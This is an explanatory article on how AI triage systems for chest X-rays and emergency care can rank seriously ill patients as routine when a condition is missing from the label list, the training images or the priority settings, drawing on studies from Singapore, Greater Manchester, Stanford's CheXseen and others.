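# How AI triage systems misclassify patients when a condition is missing from their settings or training data

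## How a triage system turns a patient into a priority

An AI triage system is software that assigns patients, or their scans, an order of urgency. Triage is much older than the software. A nurse does it when sending one patient straight to a doctor and another to the waiting room. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) defines triage as a systematic assessment of urgency and risk that determines the level, timing and pathway of care. The paper adds that triage in general practice does not establish a diagnosis.

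Undertriage means giving a patient a lower urgency than their condition warrants. One reason software undertriages patients is that their condition is missing from its labels, its training data, or the settings that link findings to priorities. A condition, finding or subtype that is missing in this way is called an omitted category. The system can rank a seriously ill patient in an omitted category as routine without showing an error message.

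### Three kinds of system

Radiology departments use triage software on scans that are waiting for a report. This queue is called the worklist, and departments often read it in order of arrival. The software analyses each image as it comes in and flags those that appear to show something urgent, which gives those cases a higher priority. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a radiology department into nine stages and puts worklist prioritisation sixth, just before interpretation, so the software has usually ranked an image before any radiologist looks at it.

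Some products reorder the worklist, while others only send a notification. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* treats this difference as important to how well they work. The US regulatory definition, as reproduced by FindLaw, describes the more cautious kind, which notifies clinicians that time-sensitive images are available, removes nothing from the reading queue, and leaves standard care as the default for every case. Many of these products look for only a few conditions. *AI in imaging*, a review of regulation, found that 69% of the devices in the US triage category analyse head CT scans for bleeding, stroke or other acute brain injury. Most of the rest analyse chest CT scans for a clot in the lung's arteries or a tear in the aorta.

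Emergency departments use software that scores the patient rather than an image. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes how one such product, Infermedica, worked in an Istanbul hospital. A nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, plus any known medical history and risk factors. The software adapts its follow-up questions to the answers, compares the answers with a medical knowledge base, and returns a risk score and a suggested colour: red for immediate, yellow for urgent, green for non-urgent. It uses vital signs such as blood pressure and oxygen saturation only if the hospital has configured it to do so.

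Online symptom tools reach patients earlier still, usually at home. Symptom checkers advise patients directly, often with no clinician involved. Other tools sit inside the web forms people use to contact a general practice, and they recommend self-care, a routine review, an urgent appointment or the emergency department. Alamoudi and colleagues report that patients in England submitted about 2.7 million online consultation requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025, the highest monthly figure in their data, though by no means all of those forms use AI. One weakness of the forms is that a practice learns only what they collect. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body found that online tools did not always let practices gather the information they needed to decide on care, according to Clinical Services Journal's *HSSIB highlights patient and staff concerns over GP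 online consultation tools*.

### One chest X-ray, step by step

A patient might arrive at hospital with a fever and a cough, have a chest X-ray, and turn out to have pneumonia. *Pneumonia in adults*, clinical guidance for England from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), explains that in pneumonia the air sacs of the lung fill with microorganisms, fluid and inflammatory cells. The filled part of the lung looks pale on an X-ray, where air-filled lung looks dark. Radiologists call the pale area consolidation when the material in the airspaces hides the blood vessels and airways underneath, according to *Practical Imaging Interpretation in Patients Suspected of Having Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

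Pneumonia is a diagnosis, whereas consolidation is a finding, meaning an abnormality that the software can report. The two often occur together, but cancer can also cause consolidation. A chest X-ray product that "covers pneumonia" may well do so only by detecting consolidation.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete triage pipeline at a hospital in Singapore, where eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays with a commercial model, Lunit INSIGHT CXR. The system took a single frontal image as input and could not process side-on, oblique or apical views, which the researchers excluded.

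The model then scores the image. Models like this come out of supervised learning, which Irmici, Cè and colleagues (2023), in *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, explain with pneumonia itself as the example: experts mark each training image 1 if it shows pneumonia and 0 if it does not, and the algorithm searches for a function that reproduces those marks from the image alone. What the experts marked fixes what the model can output. That fixed set is the label list, and in Singapore it had ten entries:

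- consolidation, nodules, fibrosis (scarring), calcification and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue);
- pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall);
- cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), mediastinal widening (a broadened central chest) and pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen).

The model produces a probability for each finding, and a threshold turns that probability into a yes or a no. If our patient's X-ray scores 0.7 for consolidation, the system reports consolidation at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. These numbers are made up; the Singapore team fixed its real thresholds before the study began. Lowering a threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms.

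The priority settings are a table that then links each finding to a place in the queue. In Singapore the table had four levels. Pneumothorax and pneumoperitoneum were "critical". Consolidation, nodules, pleural effusion, mediastinal widening and cardiomegaly were "urgent". Atelectasis, calcification and fibrosis were "nonurgent", and an X-ray with none of the ten findings was "normal". Our patient has consolidation and is therefore urgent. The table is applied after the model has detected the findings, so if somebody had put consolidation in the same row as fibrosis, the model would have detected the pneumonia just as well but the patient would have dropped a level. Sometimes the supplier fills in this table and sometimes the hospital must, as with the 124-finding product that Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) configured for Greater Manchester in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected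 chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

The priority level sets an X-ray's position on the worklist. Of the 1,054 X-rays, 28 were critical, 442 urgent, 169 nonurgent and 415 normal, so about two-fifths shared the "urgent" level. A radiologist then opens the image, sees the model's findings with a heat map and probability for each, accepts or rejects them, and types in anything the ten labels do not cover, such as a catheter or a bone lesion. The radiologists rejected at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases and added something the model had not flagged in 3.1%.

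A different product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, targets two findings, pleural effusion and pneumothorax, according to the US clearance summary that Innolitics reproduces. Our patient has consolidation and neither of those, so this software would not flag the same X-ray, even though it is working as designed.

### Why pneumonia can be urgent

NICE asks hospitals to have processes for diagnosing community-acquired pneumonia, including a chest X-ray, within four hours of a patient's arrival, and to give the first antibiotics within the same four hours. Hospital doctors estimate the patient's risk of death with the CURB65 score, which gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, rapid breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The risk is below 3% for patients who score 0 or 1 and above 15% for those who score 3 or more.

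None of those five items comes from the X-ray. Software that works from the image alone can detect probable consolidation, but it lacks the information that separates a patient who can go home with tablets from one who may need intensive care. Whoever writes the priority settings therefore has to choose one level for consolidation that applies to both patients, and a level low enough to suit the mild case will undertriage the severe one.

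### Counting the errors

The basic accuracy measures all come from one table. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 chest X-rays through software that flags consolidation, and 50 of the patients have pneumonia. These counts are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

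Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition the system looks for, here 855 out of 860, or 99.4%. For a real system, Sridharan and colleagues cite an earlier validation on 20,944 X-rays at the same hospital, in which sensitivity ranged from 82% to 93% depending on the triage level.

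Negative predictive value is high whenever the condition is rare, even if the software misses every case. If 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and the software flags nobody, its sensitivity is zero, but its negative predictive value is still 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. A supplier who quotes only the negative predictive value tells a hospital very little about what happens to patients who have the condition.

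### Where a category can be missing

A condition can drop out at five places between the patient and the queue.

- The label list may have no entry for the condition, in which case the model has no output with which to report it.
- The training examples may contain few or no cases of the condition, so that the model handles it badly even where a label nominally covers it.
- A single label may lump together subtypes that look different or carry different dangers, and the model may fail on one of them while its average for the label stays good.
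- The priority settings may leave out a finding that the model detects perfectly well, and then the detection changes nothing in the queue.
- The questions asked at intake may never collect the symptom or measurement that would give the condition away, as when a hospital sets up an emergency triage tool without vital signs.

In each case the system gives no sign that it has failed. It runs normally and returns a valid answer, usually "routine" or its equivalent. By contrast, the system in Singapore visibly failed to process side-on X-rays, so the researchers could count those images and set them aside. A frontal X-ray whose only abnormality was a bone lesion would have been processed without an error. It would have met that system's definition of "normal" because it showed none of the ten findings.

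A clinician can also infer almost nothing from a missing flag. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, states in its description of the product class that triage software of this type provides no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. An unflagged X-ray looks the same on the worklist whether the software checked for consolidation and found none or could not check for it.

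### An omission is different from an ordinary miss

Every detection system misses some of what it is built to detect. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran a randomised trial of a product called qXR on 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. Lung nodules are on qXR's label list. Among the X-rays where the software and the radiology report disagreed about some finding, expert reviewers concluded that the software had correctly marked 1,306 nodules and missed 343, a sensitivity of 79%. Twenty lung cancers later came to light among the 343. (The rate across all X-rays could be quite different, since these counts leave out the cases where software and report agreed on everything.)

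Those ordinary misses are serious, but the trial could count them because every image was marked yes or no for "nodule". An engineer could also reduce them immediately by lowering the threshold, though this would cause more false alarms. Changing the threshold cannot make the system identify a condition that has no label.

An omission also distorts the accuracy figures in a way that an ordinary miss does not. In an evaluation of software designed to detect only pneumothorax, the first column of the table would be headed "pneumothorax" instead of "pneumonia", and a patient with pneumonia but no pneumothorax would belong in the second column. If the software does not flag that patient, the evaluation records a correct negative. Undertriage is worse when the hospital's pneumonia patients are sicker, but the published sensitivity stays the same.

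An ordinary miss can be hard to distinguish from a failure caused by a gap in the system's settings or training data. When the gap lies in the training examples or in a subtype, the label exists and the software returns a "no" for it, so each failure looks like an ordinary miss. The gap becomes apparent when the failures are viewed together, because they are concentrated in one kind of patient. The 3.1% of cases in which the Singapore radiologists added a finding could include both kinds of error, such as a faint consolidation that scored below the threshold and a fractured rib that had no label.

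Software that looks only for pleural effusion and pneumothorax may still flag some patients with pneumonia, because they also have fluid around the lung. Staff who see those patients move up the worklist could reasonably conclude that the software is designed to detect pneumonia.

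## Findings left out of the priority settings

If the priority settings have no entry for consolidation, a patient with consolidation stays in the routine queue even when the model detects it correctly. Someone has to add the entry to the settings, because retraining the model would not change a detection that was already correct.

The example of the pneumonia patient left waiting for this reason is hypothetical, but a British team has documented the same fault with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Hospitals in Greater Manchester have published a detailed account of how they decided which findings should get priority.

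### The priority rule

A simplified version of the rule fits into six lines of pseudocode, which is a program written in near-English:

```
priority = routine
for each finding that the model detected:
    if the finding is in the priority table
       and its level is higher than priority:
        priority = the finding's level
return priority
```

Suppose a hospital's table lists pneumothorax as critical and nodules as urgent, and has no row for consolidation. The rule then gives these results:

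| Findings detected | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | Routine |
| Consolidation | Routine |
| Consolidation and a nodule | Urgent |
| Consolidation and a pneumothorax | Critical |

The program labels the pneumonia case routine because its priority settings have no row for consolidation. It gives the same label to a clear chest, where the model detected nothing.

The missing row harms only patients who have no listed finding. A patient with pneumonia and a nodule still moves up the queue, though for the wrong reason. The rule also ignores how many findings a patient has, so three urgent findings carry the same weight as one. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* lists prioritising across several suspected conditions at once as an open question.

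A hospital could avoid leaving findings out of its priority settings by giving priority to every abnormal X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues tested roughly this design. On prioritisation days, any X-ray that qXR marked as suspected abnormal triggered a notification to the worklist. qXR covers 29 types of abnormality.

Prioritising every abnormal X-ray would put too many at the front of the queue. In *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer*, a UK study that included 107,065 X-rays from the general referral population, the software classed 43.0% of X-rays from general practice and 63.5% of those from emergency departments as abnormal. An urgent case gains little from priority if more than half of the queue has it. This pushes hospitals to prioritise fewer findings, and any finding can be left out.

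Some products reduce this harm. Annalise Enterprise, a chest X-ray product, never lowers an X-ray's existing priority, according to Innolitics' account of its US filing. If an emergency doctor has already marked our patient's X-ray as urgent, it stays urgent. But an unmarked X-ray can still move down the queue. If it is 30th and the software flags 15 of the X-rays behind it, it becomes 45th.

### How Greater Manchester chose its findings

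Bramley and colleagues configured the same product family for seven acute hospital trusts. The software can detect up to 124 findings. It can serve as decision support, outlining abnormalities on the image for the person reading it. It can also triage in the background, assigning a priority based only on whether certain findings are present or absent. Each site must choose those findings in advance.

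The aim was to speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer. None of the 124 findings is "cancer", so the team had to work out which combination of masses, nodules, opacities and other abnormalities would best stand in for it. The supplier and the clinical leads began by sorting the findings into three groups:

- Critical findings might need urgent action, and the software would prioritise them whether or not they had anything to do with cancer.
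- High findings were clinically significant and might need priority. There were 41 of these.
- Standard findings did not warrant priority.

The team then needed two sets of X-rays to decide how many of the 41 high findings should move an X-ray up the queue. The first set came from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, whom the team found by linking the regional cancer registry to the X-ray archive. Each patient had an X-ray taken within six months of diagnosis, and the original radiology report had described an abnormality that needed follow-up.

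The second set contained 13,802 consecutive X-rays that GPs had requested in June and July 2024. The team ran the software on these in shadow mode, meaning that it analysed live cases but staff could not see the results, so nobody's care changed. This let the team measure how often each finding turns up in ordinary referrals. They used the registry X-rays to estimate how many cancers the software would catch, because two months of referrals contain few cancers and the team did not have time to follow the patients up.

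An Excel tool combined the two sets. Clinicians could select any group of findings and see what share of the cancers it would capture and what share of ordinary referrals it would push up the queue. A simple sum would not have worked, since one X-ray often shows several findings. The team compared three lists:

| | 18 findings | 41 findings | 32 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the team chose them | High findings with a prevalence ratio above 5 | All high findings | Clinical review |
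| Sensitivity for lung cancer | 90.80% | 97.27% | 95.87% |
| Estimated specificity | 90.01% | 62.68% | 79.11% |
| Share of GP-referred X-rays prioritised | 10.80% | 37.92% | 21.64% |
| Cancer X-rays missed, out of 1,282 | 118 | 35 | 53 |

Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag. The prevalence ratio measures how much more common a finding is in the cancer X-rays than in the ordinary referrals. The team chose the list of 32.

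The specificity is an estimate because nobody checked which of the 13,802 referred patients had cancer. The team assumed that 1% did, or 138 patients. Using the 32 findings, the software had caught 95.87% of the registry cancers, so the team estimated that it would catch 132 of these 138. The software flagged 2,987 referred X-rays, and subtracting the 132 leaves 2,855 false alarms. The other 10,809 of the 13,664 X-rays without cancer were not flagged, which gives a specificity of 79.11%.

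Because this calculation treats everyone without lung cancer alike, a patient with pneumonia who moves up the queue counts as a false alarm, just as a healthy patient would. A team could therefore raise the reported specificity by removing the finding that flags pneumonia from the priority settings.

Something like this may have happened when the list shrank from 41 findings to 32. The change took 2,247 X-rays, about 16% of all referrals, out of the priority group and led to an estimated two missed cancers. That is a good trade if cancer is the only concern, but the supplier and the clinical leads had classed all nine dropped findings as clinically significant. Some of those 2,247 patients may also have had a critical finding, which would have kept them near the front of the queue. The study did not measure what was wrong with the others or how much longer they would have waited.

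Bramley and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that delays to less critical findings could affect patients with conditions other than cancer. For a patient with pneumonia, this is the study's most important limitation. The negative predictive value of 99.95% does not measure this risk because it refers only to lung cancer, and it would be high for such a rare condition anyway.

The assumed 1% had little effect on specificity, which stayed between 78.73% and 79.87% when the team tried values from 0.5% to 2%. A bigger problem is that the clinicians chose the 32 findings using the same X-rays, all from one region, that the team then used to measure the findings' performance. The authors accept that this is calibration and that nobody has yet validated the list elsewhere. The authors' affiliations include Annalise.ai, which makes the software, and Sectra, whose platform ran it.

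The sensitivity of 95.87% is probably higher than a hospital would see, because the team left out cancers that were invisible on the X-ray or that the original report had not described. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (2026) describes a test of seven products, including Annalise's, on 5,235 patients, in which sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%.

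### How a prevalence ratio can push pneumonia off the list

The prevalence ratio is the share of cancer X-rays that show a finding, divided by the share of ordinary referrals that show it. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 X-rays from patients with lung cancer and 10,000 from ordinary referrals.

| Finding | Cancer X-rays | Ordinary referrals | Prevalence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung mass | 300 (30%) | 200 (2%) | 15 |
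| Consolidation | 120 (12%) | 1,000 (10%) | 1.2 |
| Pneumothorax | 5 (0.5%) | 50 (0.5%) | 1.0 |

With a cut-off of 5, only the lung mass stays on the list. Consolidation has a ratio near 1 because pneumonia makes it common among people without cancer. Pneumothorax has a ratio of exactly 1 because in this example it is unrelated to cancer. Both findings can be urgent, but the ratio does not measure urgency.

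Workload also gives a team trying to find cancer with a limited number of radiologists a sensible reason to leave consolidation off the priority list. Adding it to this hospital's list could move as many as 1,000 more X-rays, a tenth of the queue, to the front, and would catch at most 120 of the 1,000 cancers.

Real ratios for consolidation are higher than the invented one, but they can still fall below a cut-off of 5. In *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer*, the software found consolidation in 36.9% of 4,408 cancer X-rays and 12.9% of the referrals, a ratio of 2.9. Nodules had a ratio of 3.0. Of the 19 findings, only "lung nodule malignancy" had a ratio above 5. Greater Manchester used a different set of findings, so its cut-off does not apply directly to these 19, but a hospital that used it without adjusting it would have left consolidation out of its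 priority settings.

The ratio also depends on who is in each group. In Greater Manchester, the cancer patients averaged 71 years old and the referred patients 60. Curvature of the spine, thinning bones and spinal arthritis were more common in the cancer group, which Bramley and colleagues attributed to age. A purely statistical list could therefore include a harmless sign of ageing and leave out pneumonia.

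Season could matter too. The Greater Manchester referrals were collected in June and July, but pneumonia is more common in winter. A winter sample would probably contain more consolidation, which would lower the ratio for consolidation and make that finding look even less useful.

### What protects an urgent finding that has nothing to do with cancer

Greater Manchester's method has two safeguards against this. The first is the critical group. Any finding in it moves the patient up the queue regardless of the finding's ratio, so the patient with pneumothorax in the invented example would still be prioritised. This works only if someone has put the finding in the group. Consolidation is hard to place because it can mean a mild infection or a life-threatening one, and a panel could reasonably leave it out.

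The second safeguard is clinical review. Chest radiologists, reporting radiographers (who are trained to interpret X-rays) and respiratory physicians from the seven trusts went through the high-priority findings and decided which to keep. They weighed each finding's link to lung cancer against its clinical relevance and the workload it would create, so they could drop a finding such as consolidation even though they knew it can be dangerous.

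In the main text of the Greater Manchester paper, Bramley and colleagues list consolidation as something the software can detect but do not give its priority group. They place diffuse airspace opacity, a widespread paleness that pneumonia can also cause, in the high group, where it had one of the highest prevalence ratios. Pneumonia-like findings therefore cannot all be assumed to have low ratios. Even so, a rule for widespread opacity might miss a pneumonia confined to one part of the lung.

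A hospital may also decide at the outset that the project covers only cancer. In *AI deployment fundamentals public consultation*, a draft of guidance for hospitals, the Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to agree on a scope early and gives "cancer only" as one option, alongside sorting normal from abnormal X-rays and detecting multiple conditions. Under a cancer-only scope, a priority table that omits consolidation is correct, but it becomes dangerous when staff forget the scope and take "routine" to mean that the patient can wait.

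### A documented case with pleural effusion

Pettit, Ryan and colleagues (2025) found an omission of this kind in Annalise Enterprise before it went into clinical use. They ran the software on past chest X-rays from 538 adults whom GPs and outpatient clinics had referred to one NHS trust. Human reviewers judged 64 of the X-rays "clinically remarkable", meaning they showed signs of urgent suspected lung cancer or another acute problem. The software picked out 40 of the 64, a sensitivity of 62.5%.

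Pettit and colleagues then looked at the 24 patients the system had missed. Seven had a simple pleural effusion, which the settings classed as unremarkable but the radiologist had considered remarkable in these patients. When the team edited one entry in the settings to move simple effusion into a higher category, the system caught all seven, and sensitivity rose to 73.4% (47 of 64).

This is good evidence that the settings alone can cause undertriage, because the images and the model stayed the same. Changing the settings added only about 12 false alarms among the 474 unremarkable X-rays, lowering specificity from 86.3% to 83.8%.

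However, the numbers are small, and the team tested the correction on the same X-rays that had revealed the problem. Three of the five authors worked for the supplier. After the correction, 17 of the 64 remarkable X-rays were still unflagged, so the effusion setting accounted for less than a third of the original misses.

Simple effusion had an entry in the settings, but its priority was set too low, whereas the consolidation in our pneumonia example has no entry. The rule returns the same result for both. The case also shows why a hospital has to check individual misses. The system had correctly flagged all four urgent suspected cancers in the sample, so a team that checked only for cancer would have found nothing wrong.

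### Other ways a listed finding can fail to count

A finding listed in the table at the right priority level can still have no effect if its detection threshold is too high. The software then records the finding as absent and doesn't look up its priority.

NHS Grampian, in north-east Scotland, limited how many X-rays its software would flag. SHTG, which assesses health technologies for the NHS in Scotland, describes the process in *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinician review of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025). Two consultant radiologists worked with Annalise to calibrate the software to the number of urgent reports and CT scans that staff could handle. A more sensitive calibration would have produced more false alarms than the department had staff to review.

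SHTG concluded that the software might lack sensitivity as a result. The software flagged 78% of the patients whom clinicians judged to need an urgent CT scan, and 82% of those who had lung cancer. The negative predictive value for lung cancer nevertheless rounded to 100%. The evaluation does not show how many of the misses a lower threshold would have prevented, since some cancers are hard to detect on an X-ray.

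Grampian calibrated its software to identify people who needed an urgent CT scan for possible lung cancer. During the evaluation, the software analysed every chest X-ray in the health board, whoever had requested it, but SHTG assessed the results only for adults referred by their GP. SHTG's accuracy figures therefore don't measure how well the software handles emergency patients with pneumonia.

The rule could also fail after a software update. If a new version reported "airspace opacity" where the old one had reported "consolidation", and nobody edited the table, the program would find no matching row and return "routine". It would also return "routine" if the table relied on a finding from a module the hospital had not bought or switched on. Both cases are hypothetical and follow from the logic of the rule.

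Unchanged settings can also become wrong when the patients change. Phillips's *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey* describes a hospital that introduced software from Annalise (now Harrison.ai) for GP patients in September 2024 and extended it to the emergency department in March 2025. Priority settings that suit GP patients may not suit emergency patients. A GP often requests an X-ray to look for cancer in someone with a persistent cough, while an emergency doctor is more likely to be looking for something that needs treatment the same day. Phillips does not mention whether the hospital revised its settings when it extended the software to the emergency department.

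Staff at the Royal Surrey can adjust the software's sensitivity, but they told Phillips that it has difficulty distinguishing more severe cases from milder ones. Raising the priority of consolidation would therefore move mild pneumonias up the queue along with the dangerous ones. Trusts in the same imaging network also have to agree on their configurations. Five trusts in the Royal Surrey's network use the product, so a hospital that discovers a missing finding may need the consent of the other four to add it.

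## Diseases missing from the label list or the training images

Editing the priority settings does not help a patient whose disease the model cannot report. Someone has to change the model or run a second program alongside it.

A disease can be missing from the labels alone or from the images as well. Pneumonia is common enough that a large chest X-ray dataset will nearly always include it, but the model cannot report pneumonia unless someone labelled those images. A new disease is missing from the images too, as covid-19 was from every dataset collected before late 2019. This difference affects which remedies work.

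### Why a fixed list cannot return "something else"

The last step of a classifier produces a number, called a score, for each label. The software then converts the scores into probabilities, usually in one of two ways.

Softmax is the method for models that give each image exactly one label. It makes the probabilities add up to 100%:

```
probability of a label = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all labels
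```

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Suppose a model has three labels, and our patient with pneumonia gets these scores:

| Label | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.0 | 7.39 | 74% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.5 | 1.65 | 16% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.0 | 1.00 | 10% |

The calculation doesn't include pneumonia, so any image that produces these three scores comes out as 74% normal, whether the patient is healthy, has pneumonia or has a broken rib. The 74% means only that "normal" fitted better than the two alternatives, even though it looks like a fairly confident reading.

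Softmax also discards how well the best label fits the image. If we add 10 to every score, giving 12.0, 10.5 and 10.0, the percentages stay the same. An image that fits "normal" very well and an image that fits nothing well can therefore get the same percentages.

The other method gives each finding its own probability, independent of the rest. This suits chest X-rays, because one patient can have several findings at once:

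```
probability of a finding = 1 / (1 + exp(−its score))
```

If three findings score −2.0, −1.5 and −3.0, their probabilities are 12%, 18% and 5%. All three are below a 50% threshold, so the result is "no finding", which the system in Singapore would have classed as "normal".

Adding an "other" label doesn't solve the problem, because a model learns a label from examples and no collection of examples covers every disease left out. If a team filled the category with all the rare diseases it has on file, the model might recognise those but could still miss others.

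Giving "normal" its own label helps a little. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, describe a competition in which teams trained models on 142,928 chest X-rays with 30 labels, including "normal". If an X-ray's only abnormality was not on the list, the organisers gave it a zero for all 30 labels. Dong, Lin and colleagues warn that a row of zeros does not confirm that an X-ray is normal. A model trained on such rows could in principle return "not normal, and none of the other 29", which is about as close as a fixed list can get to "something else". A system that defines normal as the absence of every listed finding cannot return that answer.

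### CheXseen: removing diseases on purpose

In *CheXseen* (2021), Shi, Malhi and colleagues at Stanford University ran what they believed was the first study of how medical image classifiers perform on diseases missing from their training. They used ten labels from CheXpert, a public set of 224,316 chest X-rays. Four were available to every model that named diseases: "no disease", consolidation, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly. The team withheld the other six, the "unseen" diseases, from some of the models. These were pneumothorax, fracture, atelectasis, lung lesion, edema (fluid in the lungs) and a category for other pleural problems.

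The team trained four models:

| Model | Training images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| All Diseases | All | All ten |
| Any Disease | All | "No disease" only |
| Subset-Unlabeled | All | "No disease", consolidation, effusion, cardiomegaly |
| Subset-Unseen | Only images without any of the six withheld diseases | "No disease", consolidation, effusion, cardiomegaly |

The team trained the Subset-Unlabeled model with images of the six diseases but without their labels, and the Subset-Unseen model without either. They tested all four models on 500 X-ray studies that radiologists had labelled by majority vote.

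They compared the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose three sick patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two healthy patients score 0.4 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

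Removing only the labels made no measurable difference to how well a model could separate "any disease" from "no disease". The Subset-Unlabeled model's average AUC was within 0.001 of both models in the comparison group. This is probably because "no disease" was still on the label list. An X-ray showing only a fracture lost its fracture label, but its "no disease" label was still negative, so the model could learn that the X-ray was abnormal.

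Removing the images from training lowered performance, mainly on X-rays where a withheld disease appeared alone. On those X-rays, the Subset-Unseen model's AUC was 0.028 below the Subset-Unlabeled model's. The gap was only 0.004 where a withheld disease appeared alongside consolidation, effusion or cardiomegaly, presumably because the listed disease was enough to make the X-ray look abnormal.

These differences are small. A drop of 0.028 means that out of 1,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the model ranks 28 more pairs wrongly. Shi and colleagues conclude that models may well report "no disease" when an unlisted disease appears alone, and that the resulting delay could be life-threatening. The direction of their result supports this, but the average AUCs don't show that models miss the disease in most such patients.

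AUC could also understate the harm, because it measures only the order of the scores. If every patient with a fracture scored slightly lower than before but still above the healthy patients, the AUC would not change. But many of those patients could now fall below a hospital's fixed threshold.

In CheXseen, the Subset-Unlabeled model detected consolidation, effusion and cardiomegaly better than the All Diseases model, with an average AUC 0.033 higher. Shi and colleagues suggest that learning many diseases at once may make the tasks interfere with one another. If so, a developer might prefer a short list, because leaving some diseases out could improve its published accuracy for the rest.

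### A score for the missing diseases

The Stanford team then tried to detect the withheld diseases as a group. They trained a second, much simpler classifier on the outputs of each trained model to predict whether an X-ray showed any of the six diseases. This classifier gave each X-ray an "unseen score" between 0 and 1.

The score worked best when the team took its inputs from the penultimate layer, the stage just before the model reduces an image to one number per label. With those inputs it reached an average AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.860 using the final predictions and 0.851 using a map of the image regions that influenced the model. Shi and colleagues think the penultimate layer contains information about the withheld diseases that the final layer discards. The Subset-Unseen model did nearly as well as the rest, at 0.870, even though its training included no images of the six diseases.

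However, the second classifier was trained on 200 labelled studies that included the six diseases. The result therefore shows that a modest number of examples helps a lot, not that software can detect a disease without any examples of it. If hospital staff realise that their software has no label for pneumonia, they may need a few hundred labelled X-rays rather than a few hundred thousand. The evidence comes from one dataset and six diseases, though, with no test at another hospital.

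### Asking only whether the X-ray is abnormal

A developer can avoid the label list by training a model to classify X-rays only as normal or abnormal. The model doesn't need to identify the disease, so a patient with an unlisted disease can still move up the queue.

*Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues, 2020) describes such a model, built at Google Health from about 250,000 X-rays taken in five Indian cities. The team removed every known case of tuberculosis from the training images, which also contained no cases of covid-19, and then tested the model on two sets of X-rays for each disease. The last two columns below use a threshold they set for high sensitivity.

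| Test set | Patients with the disease | AUC | X-rays called normal | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis 1 | 52% | 0.95 | 43.1% | 0.88 |
| Tuberculosis 2 | 40% | 0.97 | 38.3% | 0.98 |
| Covid-19, first set | 32% | 0.68 | 5.9% | 0.85 |
| Covid-19, second set | 48% | 0.65 | 9.8% | 0.56 |

The tuberculosis results are impressive, but tuberculosis may have been an easy test. It often causes consolidation or fluid around the lung. Even without tuberculosis cases, the training images probably contained many similar-looking shadows from other lung diseases.

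The covid-19 results look poor partly because of how the test counted errors. Everyone in those sets had been tested for covid-19, and between a quarter and a third of the covid-negative X-rays showed another abnormality. The model was right to classify these as abnormal, but doing so lowered its AUC. Some covid-19 patients also have normal chest X-rays, so no image classifier could identify them.

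The figures in the table imply that the model called roughly 97% of the covid-19 X-rays abnormal in one set and 91% in the other. But it called more than 90% of all the X-rays abnormal, so it did little to sort them for triage. The few it called normal weren't safe to ignore either, since 44% of those in the second set came from patients with covid-19. Radiologists who read the same set did only slightly better, at 38% (a negative predictive value of 0.62).

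Nabulsi and colleagues also simulated a worklist that put the X-rays most likely to be abnormal first. The average wait for abnormal cases fell by 21–28% in the tuberculosis sets and by 8–13% in the covid-19 sets. They assumed that every X-ray takes the same time to read.

A score for "abnormal" can still depend on a fixed list of findings. Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark tested a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,961 hospital patients, in a study summarised in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*. The supplier adapted the tool to put its scores for 85 separate findings on a common scale and use the highest as the X-ray's "remarkableness" score. An X-ray showing a disease that raises none of the 85 scores therefore gets a low score, just as it would in the system with ten findings, although the longer list leaves out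 fewer diseases.

The Danish study aimed to have the software report some X-rays as unremarkable without a radiologist. Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of the X-rays remarkable and 730 unremarkable. At thresholds that kept sensitivity at 98% or more, the tool correctly identified between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays, and it had fewer critical misses than the original radiology reports.

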